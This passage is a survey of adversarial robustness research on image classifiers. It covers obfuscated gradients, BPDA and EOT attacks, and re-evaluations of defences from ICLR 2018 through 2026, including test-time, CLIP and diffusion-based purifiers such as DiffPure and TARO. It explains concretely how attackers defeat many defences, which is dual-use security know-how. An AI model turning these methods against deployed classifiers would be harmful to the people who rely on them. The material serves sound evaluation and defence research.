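For the pixel above, the true average is $(3-1)/2=1$, so the attacker should brighten it. A single draw gives the wrong direction half the time, but the average of ten draws does so only about 5% of the time. The attacker only needs to know how the defence draws its random numbers, not which ones it will use.

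BPDA can also bypass a long chain of cleaning steps. Alternatively, the attacker can avoid differentiating through the cleaning by searching only among images that it would leave unchanged.

### Nine defences from 2018

Athalye and colleagues tried these techniques on the defences in nine papers that ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, had accepted for 2018. All nine papers reported robustness against white-box attacks but did not prove it. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks defeated six of those seven completely and one partly, within the limits each paper had set for the attacker.

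Goodfellow co-wrote one of the seven papers, which proposed thermometer encoding. This replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. It was meant to stop the network from responding in a nearly linear way, which Goodfellow and colleagues had argued in 2014 was the cause of adversarial examples. In the original tests on CIFAR-10, the encoding gave 50% robust accuracy alone and 80% with adversarial training. Under BPDA, these figures fell to 0% and 30%, while Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, which did not use the encoding, kept 47%. The encoding had made adversarial training less effective, because the network was trained against a weak attack and did not learn to resist a stronger one.

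The original results gave reason to doubt the reported 80% accuracy under attack. Adversarial examples built on a different network, ignoring the defence, reduced the model's accuracy to 67%, so they were more effective than an attack that supposedly had full access to the defence.

Another of the seven defences randomly resized each image and added a random border. Its designers reported 32.8% accuracy under their best attack and dismissed an attack over many more random patterns as "computationally impossible". EOT reduced the accuracy to 0%, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the classifier ten times out of ten.

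One defence, Defense-GAN, partly survived. It replaces an image of a handwritten digit with the nearest image that a generative network can produce. Athalye and colleagues' attack succeeded on 45% of images. They also found adversarial examples among the images the network can produce. A perfect version of the defence would leave those examples unchanged, so the remaining protection came from its failure to find the nearest image exactly.

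The two papers that did not rely on obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce either defence's accuracy below what its paper had claimed.

### Thirteen more in 2020

Researchers responded by testing their defences against adaptive attacks. Almost none had done so in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and by 2020 nearly all did. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) then examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and got past every one using existing techniques. The researchers who proposed these defences had mostly used the right tools badly, often by reusing an attack designed for an earlier defence.

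Some defences failed because their original tests stopped the attack too early. One defence trained several networks to disagree about the wrong classes, and its original evaluation reported 48.4% accuracy at a budget of 0.01. That evaluation ran the attack for ten steps, each a tenth of the budget long. Ten such steps can move a pixel's value by no more than the budget, so a pixel that starts below its original value can't reach the top of the allowed range, and one that starts above can't reach the bottom. Tripling the step size cut the accuracy to 26%. It fell to 10% with 250 steps and to 7% with three restarts. A different kind of attack, which starts from a badly distorted image and works back towards the clean one, reduced it to 0%.

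Other evaluations had used an unsuitable loss. One defence trained a network to map each image to a point near a fixed target for its class, and it classified new images by the nearest target. Its designers attacked it with cross-entropy, which required turning distances into probabilities. The chosen class typically scored near 0 and the others near −200, giving odds of about $e^{200}$ to 1, so the gradient was almost zero. Tramèr and colleagues instead used the distances directly, altering each image so that its point moved towards another class's target, and accuracy under attack fell from 24% to under 0.5%.

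An attack can also fail because it averages at the wrong stage. Mixup inference blends each image with several randomly chosen ones and averages the network's answers. Its designers tested it by running several separate attacks and averaging the resulting images. The network kept about 57% accuracy, but averaging failed attacks rarely produces a successful one. When Tramèr and colleagues included the blending in every step of a single attack, accuracy fell to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% that the same network scored without the defence.

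The k-winners-take-all defence deliberately obfuscates the gradient. It keeps only the largest signals in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image can switch many signals on or off. Tramèr and colleagues got around this by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points around each image and following the overall slope. Their attack reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained network with this defence from 50% to 0.16%, well below what adversarial training achieves without k-winners-take-all.

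One classifier was vulnerable to the repetition Goodfellow describes. It estimated its scores from random samples, and the estimates were so noisy that it misclassified an unaltered digit 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker could keep sending the same clean image until the classifier made a mistake.

Tramèr and colleagues brought the accuracy of most of the thirteen defended models down to that of the undefended or ordinary adversarially trained model, so those defences had added nothing. They judged the evidence for the underlying ideas worthless but did not rule out the ideas themselves. Because no single attack worked on all thirteen, they inferred that nobody could automate adaptive attacks.

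### Nine test-time defences in 2022

Test-time defences are especially prone to these errors because purifying an input or adjusting the model often takes many steps and random draws. Croce and colleagues re-tested nine defences that run an iterative procedure on each input. They compared each with its static model, the same classifier with the test-time procedure switched off. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent, at a perturbation budget of 8/255 except where noted. The defences are ordered by how much robust accuracy they added to the static model.

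| Test-time defence | Reported | Re-tested | Static model | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AID-purifier: removes what a detector finds suspicious | 52.65 | 43.8 | 49.3 | 40× |
| Hedge defence (HD): raises the loss for all classes at once | 65.70 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 46× |
| Differential-equation layer | 57.76 | 52.2 | 53.9 | 2× |
| Contrastive purification: makes altered copies of an image agree | 63.83 | 58.4 | 59.4 | 407× |
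| Anti-adversary: raises confidence in the first answer | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 | 8× |
| Self-supervised purification | 51.02 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 518× |
| Single-step learned purification | 65.07 | 12.6 | 7.7 | 4× |
| Closed-loop control of internal signals (budget 2/255) | 34.5 | 5.6 | 0.0 | 59× |
| Score-based purification | 69.71 | 33.7 | 0.0 | 176× |

When Croce and colleagues rebuilt the closed-loop control defence and repeated the original attack, they measured an accuracy of 34.5%, compared with the 50% its designers had reported.

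Every figure fell, but some defences failed worse than others. The first four did slightly worse than their static models. Most of these tests used 1,000 images, so a loss of one or two points means little, and it is safer to say that these defences added nothing. Croce and colleagues also ran contrastive purification on batches of 50 images instead of 512, which may have weakened it. The anti-adversary defence also added nothing. The next three added a few points to models with little or no robustness, but required up to 518 times as much computation.

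Score-based purification, which repeatedly adds noise to an image and removes it with a generative network, is the clearest case of a real gain that was smaller than claimed. The original evaluation used BPDA, which approximates gradients, although every step of the defence had a usable gradient. When re-tested with only ten steps of an attack that used the true gradient, averaged over 200 random draws, purification raised an undefended classifier's accuracy under attack from 0% to 33.7%. That is less than half the original figure and well below the 44.04% that Madry and colleagues' network reaches on RobustBench without extra computation at test time.

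The most common error was to test the full defence with images altered to fool the static model, which researchers call a transfer attack. These images often lie just on the wrong side of the decision boundary, so almost any further change may push them back, whether or not the defence has detected anything adversarial. An attacker who knows about the defence looks for an image that the model still misclassifies after that change.

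A default setting in AutoAttack made this error worse. The software returns the original image when its attack fails or when the classifier was already wrong. This is harmless when researchers test only the static model. But a robust static model resists the attack on more than half of the images, so more than half of the supposedly attacked images that researchers then used to test the full defence were unaltered.

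The differential-equation defence illustrates the effect. Its static model had 53.9% robust accuracy. When Croce and colleagues transferred AutoAttack's output, the full defence appeared to reach 60.9%. They then transferred the most damaging altered version of every image, including images that had not fooled the static model, and the figure fell to 52.2%. The same setting explains why AutoAttack was weaker than plain projected gradient descent in the original evaluations of HD and contrastive purification, although it combines several stronger attacks.

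The anti-adversary defence could not make the classifier more robust because, apart from rare rounding effects, it always returns the static model's own answer. It takes the static model's prediction, adjusts the image to make the model more confident in that prediction, and classifies the result. If an attack has made the model classify a cat as a dog, the defence makes it more confident in "dog". Robust accuracy still seemed to rise to 79.2%, because the model now reported high confidence almost everywhere and attacks that rely on confidence had no useful signal. An attack that uses only the predicted class reduced accuracy to 66.6% with or without the defence. Replaying adversarial images built on the static model reduced it to 63.7%, again with or without the defence.

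Self-supervised purification takes extra computation because it runs five cleaning steps at each of eleven strengths and keeps the best result. Croce and colleagues attacked it by averaging the gradient over the intermediate images as well as the final one, which pushed the whole cleaning process towards a wrong answer.

A gain can also reflect a poor starting point. On a set of house-number photographs, AID-purifier raised robust accuracy from 10.5% to 29.1%, but Croce and colleagues report that ordinary adversarial training gives more than 40% on the same images.

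### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), by Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan, looked like a stronger candidate. The defence makes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and takes a prediction from each of several layers of the network. It combines these predictions with a rule called CrossMax, which is meant to keep any one layer or class from dominating. Without adversarial training, Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, the 100-class version. The defence also had a property that researchers associate with real robustness. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan started from a blank image and changed it freely to make the network classify it as a cat, features of a cat appeared.

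In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) first checked whether the original attack could find adversarial examples. They retrained the last layer of the network so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, but the attack found one for only 60% of the images.

They then trained the defence with the published code and strengthened the attack in stages. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 88.9% on clean images and 61.8% under AutoAttack. Projected gradient descent with 500 steps reduced it to 54.0%. They next replaced CrossMax with a plain average, attacked that version and tested the resulting images on the real defence. This caused the largest further drop, to 32.6%. It worked because the two versions were nearly identical and only the averaged one had a usable gradient. Adding EOT reduced accuracy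 to 27.5%, and using more steps, more draws and a different loss reduced it to 11.3%. Using whichever of this attack and a second one worked better on each image left accuracy at 10.9% on CIFAR-10 and 13.6% on CIFAR-100.

The re-test also needed correcting. An earlier version put the defence's accuracy near zero, but Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, found that the attack had exceeded its own 8/255 limit on changes to the image. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round measured the limit from the previous round's output instead of from the clean image, so the total change could reach 160/255. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the bug and published corrected figures. They now save the altered images and check them with a separate program, which catches errors of this kind.

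Fort measured more than 20% on CIFAR-100 with a larger version of the defence, but called the figure preliminary. Fort also argued that some successful attacks change what people see, and reported that a lecture audience mistook an altered image of a house for a road and an altered image of the sea for a mountain. This is weak evidence because it involved only two images and a short list of possible answers, but Bartoldson and colleagues saw something similar in their own network's errors.

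Fort and Lakshminarayanan's defence probably offers some protection. In the re-tests, it kept between 11% and a little over 20% accuracy under attack, whereas an ordinary network keeps 0%. But that is far less than they claimed and far below what adversarial training achieves on CIFAR-10.

### Sabre and its four versions

Sabre, a defence that filters an image before classifying it, deserves no such partial credit. IEEE S&P, a top computer-security conference, accepted it for 2024. Carlini (2024) pointed out in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* that some of the published results were impossible. Sabre appeared to keep 92.66% accuracy under an attack budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn every image the same plain grey. On a set of spoken commands, its reported accuracy rose from 83.57% without an attack to 95.68% under one.

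Sabre's designers had applied BPDA to a filter that already had a usable gradient, which replaced that gradient with a worse one. When Carlini removed BPDA by changing one line of code, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0%. The designers then added a rounding step, with a smooth version to give attackers a gradient, but a bug made that gradient point away from the adversarial examples almost everywhere. Applying BPDA to this step, which took one line of code, raised the attack's success rate to 100% on a model that Carlini had trained. A third version rounded without any smoothing, and its accuracy fell from an apparent 90% to 0% when Carlini left the rounding out during the attack. Against the fourth version, the standard attack made the classifier more accurate, but accuracy fell to 4% when Carlini reversed the direction of the attack's steps.

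### The same errors in 2025 and 2026

Much recent work on test-time defences concerns CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them with written descriptions. Adversarial training takes a lot of computation for models of this size, so a defence that leaves the model unchanged is attractive. However, researchers usually test these defences by attacking CLIP without the defence, then running the resulting images through the defended model.

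*Beyond False Stability* (2026) builds its attacks before applying the defence. It calls this the standard white-box setting and defends it as realistic because attackers can download CLIP but may not know what defence is in place. The threat model is coherent, but it assumes that the defence stays secret. *ReACT-CLIP* (Malik, Aremu and colleagues, 2026) builds its attacks the same way and reports about 60% accuracy at every budget from 1/255 to 16/255. Athalye and colleagues had listed such a flat result as a sign of a failing attack, since an attacker with sixteen times the budget should do much better.

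Su and Balogh (2025) reported even stranger results in *ATAC*. Their defence flips and rotates the image, measures how CLIP's internal representation shifts, and corrects the representation by seven times the average shift. Accuracy under attack averaged 80.94% across 13 datasets, whereas undefended CLIP classifies only 62.57% of clean images correctly. On photographs from 211 countries, the defended model identified the country 16.45% of the time without an attack and 65.55% of the time with one.

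An attack should not improve a classifier's performance on a geography task. The likely explanation is that the attacker used the true label to decide which way to push the image, so a defence that reverses the push partly recovers the label. Su and Balogh acknowledge that their method exploits a flaw in untargeted attacks. They also tested adaptive attacks and attacks that reduce or remove the flaw, and report that their defence still did better than other test-time defences. They describe its robustness against adaptive attacks as "nontrivial", a much weaker claim than the main figures suggest.

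Several older CLIP defences have failed against stronger attacks. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) reports that test-time counterattack, which alters an image to push it away from where an attacker may have moved it, is highly vulnerable to a 100-step attack, whereas Su and Balogh had used ten steps. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) found that test-time counterattack, HD and the anti-adversary defence all had close to zero robustness under AutoAttack.

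Even so, *Backdoor as Probe* (2026), which appeared eight months later, reports robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 40.5% for HD and 78.5% for the anti-adversary defence, against 1.1% for CLIP alone. The original anti-adversary method cannot change the model's answers, so this version must differ from it. The drop in accuracy on clean images, from 93.4% to 89.3%, also suggests a difference. A new defence that beats such baselines may still be weak.

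*Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, still lists gradient masking as unresolved and notes that researchers had used incorrect gradients to test purifiers based on diffusion models. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) found similar flaws in tests of defences that try to stop attackers from reconstructing a model's training data. Researchers had used fixed attacks and settings, and simple changes to the attacks recovered substantially more of the data.

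### Defences that held up

Some defences survive re-testing. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) compared one strong attack with a combination of 17 attacks on the top-ranked CIFAR-10 models and found that measured robustness differed by less than one percentage point. These models are static and have no random or non-differentiable components to obstruct the gradient, so a standard attack already does nearly as well as any attack can.

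Some test-time methods have also survived serious attacks. *Keep It Real* (2025) examined defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classification. One of them, Hyperprior, had only masked its gradients and failed against adaptive attacks. Another, which reconstructs more realistic images, lost little accuracy. Attacks that used its true gradient were the strongest or nearly the strongest, as expected when a defence doesn't mask its gradients. At a perturbation budget of 16/255, though, attacks that used an approximate gradient sometimes worked better, so the defence may still mask its gradients to some extent at that budget.

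Nobody knows whether most published defences would hold up if re-tested. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later work showed to be ineffective. They also collected 211 papers on distinct defences with public code and tried to run the code. They could not get most of it to work within a few hours, usually because of outdated software or missing instructions, and their benchmark includes only 46 of the defences.

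Tramèr and colleagues hold that nobody can automate the work of breaking defences. The benchmark tests whether language models can do it without human help. Among models available in early 2025, the best agent on the published research code broke 21% of the defences, and another agent broke 75% of a set that researchers had rewritten for teaching. If newer models do much better, re-testing could become a routine step before publication.

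## Can the input be cleaned before it is classified?

A purifier alters each image before classification, and engineers can put one in front of an existing classifier without retraining anything. It also needs no examples of attacks, whereas adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of change used in training. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) reports that a CIFAR-10 network trained against changes of up to 8/255 per colour value kept 49.0% accuracy against such changes, but only 4.8% against an attack that shifts pixels slightly out of place. But a purifier never has the original image, so it has to guess which details the attacker put there.

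### From filters to generative models

The simplest purifiers blur or compress the image. JPEG compression discards fine detail that people hardly notice, so it seemed plausible that it would also remove small adversarial changes. This works against an attacker who ignores the compression. In the ImageNet tests in *Keep It Real*, a classifier behind JPEG compression had 70.30% accuracy on clean images and 65.68% under such an attack at a budget of 4/255. But JPEG compression rounds numbers, which leaves the attacker without a useful gradient. When the attacker trained a smooth network to imitate the compression and used that network's gradient instead, accuracy fell to 5.19%, and to 0.24% at 8/255. Shin and Song had bypassed JPEG in much the same way in 2017.

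Later purifiers use a generative model, which learns what a given kind of image looks like and can produce new examples. They replace the input with a similar image to which the model assigns a higher probability. PixelDefend (2018) used a model that predicts each pixel from the pixels before it, and changed improbable values to more probable ones. Nie and colleagues report that it keeps 9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under BPDA. Defense-GAN, another purifier of this kind, remained partly effective when re-tested on handwritten digits.

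### How DiffPure works

Nie and colleagues' own purifier, DiffPure, uses a diffusion model, the kind of model behind many image generators. To train one, engineers add a known amount of random noise to an image and have a network predict the noise. A trained model can generate an image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. DiffPure starts partway along that path:

1. Add random noise to the incoming image, up to a chosen level $t^*$.
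2. Run the denoiser back from that level to zero in many small steps.
3. Give the result to an ordinary classifier.

If $x_{\text{adv}}$ is the incoming image and $\epsilon$ is random noise drawn from a normal distribution, the noisy image is

$$x_{t^*}=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t^*}}\;x_{\text{adv}}+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t^*}}\;\epsilon .$$

The number $\bar\alpha_{t^*}$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise level rises, so the image fades while the noise grows. In its simplest form, each step back is

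$$x_{t-1}=\frac{x_t-c_t\,\hat\epsilon_t}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}+\sigma_t z,\qquad c_t=\frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}} .$$

Here $\hat\epsilon_t$ is the network's prediction of the noise, $c_t$ sets how much of it to subtract, and $\alpha_t$ is the single-step counterpart of $\bar\alpha_t$. The step subtracts a small part of the predicted noise, rescales the image and adds a little fresh noise $z$ of size $\sigma_t$. DiffPure solves a continuous equation that these steps approximate. Two runs on the same image give different results because the software draws new random numbers both when it adds noise and when it removes it.

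For CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues set $t^*$ to 0.1, a tenth of the way to pure noise. With the usual noise schedule, this multiplies the image by about 0.95 and adds noise with a typical size of 41 on the 0–255 colour scale. If an attacker has raised a red value from 100 to 108, the noisy value will usually land between about 70 and 150.

Nie and colleagues explain the defence by saying that the noise "washes out" the attack. They prove that the population of attacked images and the population of clean images become harder to tell apart as both receive more noise, but the theorem does not give the size of this effect at $t^*=0.1$. By a rough calculation, the noise alone does not hide an attack that moves all 3,072 values of a single image by the full 8 steps. The attack's changes are coordinated, while random noise mostly cancels, so the shift along the attack's own direction is still about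 ten times the typical noise. The defence therefore depends heavily on what the denoiser does next.

### How much noise to add

Too little noise leaves the attack in place. Too much erases the class, and the denoiser may turn the remains of a cat into a convincing dog. Nie and colleagues bound the distance between the purified image $\hat x$ and the clean image $x$. With high probability, and in simplified notation,

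$$\|\hat x-x\|\;\le\;\|\delta\|+C_1\sqrt{e^{2\gamma}-1}+C_2\,\gamma ,$$

where $\delta$ is the attacker's change, $\gamma$ grows with the noise level and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. With no noise, $\gamma$ is zero and the purifier returns the attacked image. More noise makes both of the other terms larger. The bound is never smaller than the attack itself, so it cannot show that purification brings an image closer to the clean one.

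In Nie and colleagues' tests, raising the noise level $t^*$ from 0.075 to 0.1 lowered clean accuracy from 91.03% to 89.02% and raised accuracy under a BPDA attack from 77.43% to 81.40%. The best setting depends on the attack used to choose it. Nie and colleagues found the highest robust accuracy at 0.075 under AutoAttack, while Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, used a stronger attack and found the peak at 0.2. A defender who tunes a purifier against a weak attack is therefore likely to add too little noise.

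### From 71% to about 42%

Nie and colleagues reported that DiffPure had a robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10, measured on 512 images at the usual budget of 8/255. The best adversarially trained network of the same design, without extra training data, had 65.24%. They tested DiffPure more carefully than most, running AutoAttack against the whole defence and averaging each gradient over 20 random draws, but the weak point of their evaluation was how they computed the gradient.

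Working backwards through a long chain of denoising steps normally means storing every intermediate calculation, which takes more memory than a graphics card has. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which stores only the end result and reconstructs the image's path through the steps by solving a second equation in reverse. The method is exact in theory, but a computer solves the equation approximately, so the reconstructed path can drift from the original.

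Lee and Kim avoided the memory limit with a different approximation. A denoiser can remove the same amount of noise in a few large steps as in many small ones, so they computed the gradient through a shortened version of the defence, storing the intermediate calculations as usual, and tested the resulting images on the full version. Against 200 steps of projected gradient descent with 20 random draws per step, the defence kept 74.38% accuracy when the attack used the adjoint gradient and 46.84% when it used the gradient from the shortened version. With the latter gradient, the defence kept 63.60% accuracy against AutoAttack, which is unreliable against randomised defences.

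The number of random draws used to compute each gradient also makes a large difference to the measured accuracy. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that DiffPure's accuracy under a 20-step attack was 69.04% with one draw per gradient and 55.96% with ten.

*DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) reached 46.88% with a different method. It saves the intermediate images and recomputes one segment of the chain at a time, which keeps memory use almost constant. It also gives the attacker a second objective. At many denoising steps, this objective pushes the partly denoised image away from the image that had the same amount of noise while noise was being added. A useful signal can then reach the input without passing through the whole chain, where it might vanish. The attack continues after the classifier first gets an image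 wrong, because the classifier may get it right on the next random draw.

A third group's paper, *ADBM* (2024), tested DiffPure with a larger classifier and reduced its robust accuracy to 45.83%. The original claim for that classifier was 71.29%, and Lee and Kim had measured 51.13%.

The close agreement between 46.84% and 46.88% turned out to be partly luck. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, store each intermediate image and its random draws, then recompute each step exactly when working backward to compute the gradient. This roughly doubles the computing time but avoids approximating the gradient. They score each attack image only after it is finished, running it through the purifier 50 times and using the average output to decide whether the attack worked. Scored this way, images produced with DiffAttack's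 code left DiffPure with 61.57% accuracy. Du and colleagues warn that a test that stops at the first misclassification overstates the attack's success, because the same image may be classified correctly on the next draw.

Their own attack left accuracy at 42.75%, or 45.69% when they purified each image only once. The table lists the results for DiffPure with the smaller classifier.

| Test | Gradient | Attack and scoring | Robust accuracy (%) |
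|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Adjoint | AutoAttack, 20 draws | 70.64 |
| Lee and Kim | Adjoint | Projected gradient descent, 20 draws | 74.38 |
| Lee and Kim | Shortened process | AutoAttack | 63.60 |
| Lee and Kim | Shortened process | Projected gradient descent, 20 draws | 46.84 |
| Kang and colleagues | Segment by segment | Extra objective along the chain | 46.88 |
| Du and colleagues, re-scoring DiffAttack | Segment by segment | Average of 50 purifications | 61.57 |
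| Du and colleagues | Exact | 20 draws, average of 50 purifications | 42.75 |

The strongest tests agree reasonably well, given that chance alone can move these figures by two points or more with about 500 images. In those tests, DiffPure scores close to Madry and colleagues' early adversarially trained network and about 30 points below the best network on RobustBench. DiffPure does give an ordinary classifier real resistance to these attacks, unlike most of the defences re-tested since 2018, but contrary to the original claim, it does not beat adversarial training.

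Putting a purifier in front of an adversarially trained classifier does not help either. Nie and colleagues had reported that DiffPure made such a classifier more robust. In Lee and Kim's tests, one had 69.03% robust accuracy alone, 58.24% behind a purifier with $t^*=0.1$ and 52.97% with $t^*=0.2$. This is probably because the purifier blurs or invents details, which gives the classifier a worse image.

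Other purifiers lost more accuracy once attackers had better gradients. GDMP, a diffusion purifier, steers the denoiser to keep its output close to the incoming image, and so preserve the class. This improved accuracy on clean images, but under attack the incoming image is the adversarial one. GDMP's accuracy was 75.59% under BPDA and 24.06% under Lee and Kim's attack. Under the latter, it was 38.44% without steering and 6.88% when steering used a stricter measure of similarity.

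Du and colleagues found an even larger drop in accuracy for a purifier that assigns each image a number called its energy, which is low for natural-looking images, and moves the input toward lower energy in 1,500 small random steps. Its accuracy was 54.9% when earlier researchers attacked it with BPDA, and 6.08% when Du and colleagues used exact gradients. They had slightly altered the purifier to make its gradients smoother, but the altered version still had 49.8% accuracy under BPDA, so the alteration explains little of the drop.

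### Does purification remove the attack?

*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) found that purification moves attacked images further from the clean originals, whereas removing the attacker's change should bring them closer. On CIFAR-10, the average distance from the clean images rose from 1.08 before purification to 3.64 after it (the distance is the square root of the summed squared differences, with colour values from 0 to 1). The largest change to any single value rose from 0.031, the most the attacker was allowed, to 0.316. A measure meant to reflect how similar two images look to people also got worse. The same happened with ImageNet photographs, with other attacks, and with harmless random changes in place of an attack.

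Most of this movement comes from the purifier's own random draws. Liu and Wei estimate that the draws affect the output about 170 times as much as small differences in the input do. To isolate the effect of the input, they held the draws fixed and purified many slightly different versions of one image. The versions' average distance from their common centre fell from about 1.00 to 0.24. A given set of draws thus moves all the versions to a new location and shrinks their spread to about a quarter of what it was. Liu and Wei call this reduction in spread "compression".

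They therefore divide DiffPure's robustness into two parts. The compression gives real robustness because it shrinks the attacker's change relative to the new position, and models that compress more strongly gain more. The rest comes from unpredictability, since an attacker who averages the gradient over many draws finds a direction that is fairly good for all of them but not the best for the defence's actual draw. Liu and colleagues reached a similar view. DiffPure keeps only 16.8% when the attacker knows the draws in advance, compared with 42% to 47% in the best ordinary tests. By that comparison, well over half of its measured robustness depends on the attacker not knowing the random numbers.

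Nie and colleagues' theorem still holds, but it explains less than they hoped. Liu and Wei confirmed that purification brings the distribution of attacked images closer to that of clean ones. However, they found no consistent relation across purifiers and noise levels between how close the distributions were and how robust the classifier was.

The compression also depends on what the diffusion model has learned. Du and colleagues trained a purifier on photographs of food and used it to protect a CIFAR-10 classifier. The classifier's robust accuracy was 7.65%, compared with about 35% when the same kind of purifier was trained on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy was still 82.75%, so the food-trained purifier could reproduce animals and vehicles well enough for the classifier to classify them correctly, but it did not remove much of the attack.

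### Realistic-looking output

File compression is being used as a defence again, now in a form that resembles diffusion purification. A neural compressor uses one network to reduce an image to a short code and another to rebuild the image from that code. Some compressors are trained to reproduce the original as exactly as possible, which tends to blur fine texture. Others are trained to make the rebuilt image look real, so if the code has lost the exact pattern of leaves on a tree, they generate a plausible one.

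*Keep It Real* tested whether realism helps, using compressors with adjustable realism. With a compressor called CRDR, an attack budget of 4/255 and 400 attack steps, the classifier's accuracy was 7.68% at low realism and 19.22% at high realism. Part of the difference arises because the classifier is also more accurate on realistic images without an attack (62.02% against 46.14%). Realism still helps even relative to clean accuracy, of which the classifier kept 31% at high realism and 17% at low realism. *Keep It Real* suggests that realistic output stays within the range of images the classifier was trained on, and that the details the compressor invents mask the attacker's changes.

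The realistic version of CRDR lost much of its accuracy under longer attacks. At 4/255 its accuracy was 36.10% after ten steps, 20.84% after 100 and 19.22% after 400, where it seems to level off. At 8/255 it fell from 24.36% to 6.46% and was still falling. *Keep It Real* claims that CRDR offers "comparable robustness" to diffusion purifiers, comparing 35.88% for CRDR with 38.71% for DiffPure, but the CRDR figure comes from a ten-step attack. Realism makes such a purifier harder to attack in that the attacker needs more steps. The final accuracy is low by the standards of adversarial training, and putting CRDR in front of eleven adversarially trained networks made each one less accurate.

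### Newer purifiers and what they cost

CRDR's main advantage is speed. On one consumer graphics card, it processes 100 images in 1.5 seconds, and the classifier takes another 0.5 seconds. *Keep It Real* reports that a purifier Lee and Kim proposed as an improvement on DiffPure takes more than 60 minutes for 100 images, over 7,000 times as long as classification alone. Nie and colleagues had already conceded that DiffPure was too slow for real-time use.

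Lee and Kim's purifier is slow because it cleans each image eight times, with little noise at first and more later, and repeats the whole procedure ten times to average the answers. Its published settings for ImageNet add up to 6,200 denoising steps per image. In their own tests, it raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from DiffPure's 46.84% to 55.82%, still about ten points below adversarial training. On ImageNet at 4/255, it reached 42.15%, slightly above an adversarially trained network's 39.11%. *Keep It Real* objects that Lee and Kim tested it only with the attack that had worked on DiffPure, not with one designed for the new procedure. In a small outside test at 8/255, its robust accuracy on ImageNet was about 20%.

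Several newer purifiers have since performed poorly in an outside test. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built attack images against a low-compute diffusion purifier with only three denoising steps. They sent the same images, unchanged, through eight other purifiers. The attacker knew the classifier but had no access to the purifier under attack. The test used a perturbation budget of 4/255 and 500 photographs that every system had classified correctly before the attack.

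| Purifier | Errors when the attack ignores purification (%) | Errors under the transferred attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging filter | 31.4 | 94.2 |
| Noise and blur | 32.8 | 96.2 |
| JPEG | 19.4 | 82.2 |
| DiffPure (2022) | 6.0 | 63.6 |
| MimicDiffusion (2024) | 24.8 | 80.8 |
| ContrastDiff (2024) | 5.0 | 58.0 |
| DCDefense (2025) | 6.0 | 69.6 |
| SSNI (2025) | 6.2 | 91.2 |

Three of the four diffusion purifiers published after DiffPure did worse than it. SSNI, which chooses the amount of noise separately for each image, did little better than a simple blur. An attacker with full access to these purifiers should do at least as well as the one tested, so the measured error rates are probably too low. The attack took 2.3 minutes per image. Wang and colleagues conclude that different purifiers leave similar parts of an image open to attack, so keeping the choice of purifier secret gives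 little protection.

The same test helps explain why diffusion purifiers had looked so strong against BPDA. BPDA's simplest stand-in for the purifier is a function that leaves the image unchanged. This weakens the attack little when the filter is mild, but a diffusion purifier changes even clean images considerably. BPDA caused errors on 77.6% of images with the averaging filter and on 15.8% with DiffPure.

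TARO, a purifier that Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, proposed, abandons the single trip up and down. It adds different amounts of noise to the image and asks the denoiser for a cleaned version of each. The version cleaned from heavy noise is smooth and has probably lost most of the attack, along with some detail. The version cleaned from light noise keeps the detail and perhaps some of the attack. In the simplest case TARO combines them as

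$$u_\gamma = u_{\text{coarse}}+\gamma\,(u_{\text{fine}}-u_{\text{coarse}}),$$

moves the image towards the result and repeats. If the smooth version has a red value of 90, the detailed one has 104 and $\gamma$ is 1.5, the target is 111, so TARO can exaggerate the detail beyond either version.

Wesego and Rooshenas report that TARO has higher robust accuracy than earlier diffusion purifiers when the budget limits the change to each colour value, and weaker results when it limits the total change. They attacked the full procedure with projected gradient descent, BPDA and AutoAttack, each averaged over random draws, and with DiffBreak, which makes smooth changes spread over large areas. They also show that an attack can severely inflate the score if its gradient leaves out the repeated updates. These are their own measurements, and Wang and colleagues' re-test did not include TARO. An outside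 group could usefully start with the update rule, because TARO treats the target as a constant during each update, which cuts off one path by which a gradient could reach the input. Wesego and Rooshenas ran extra tests to check that their gains do not come from this shortcut.

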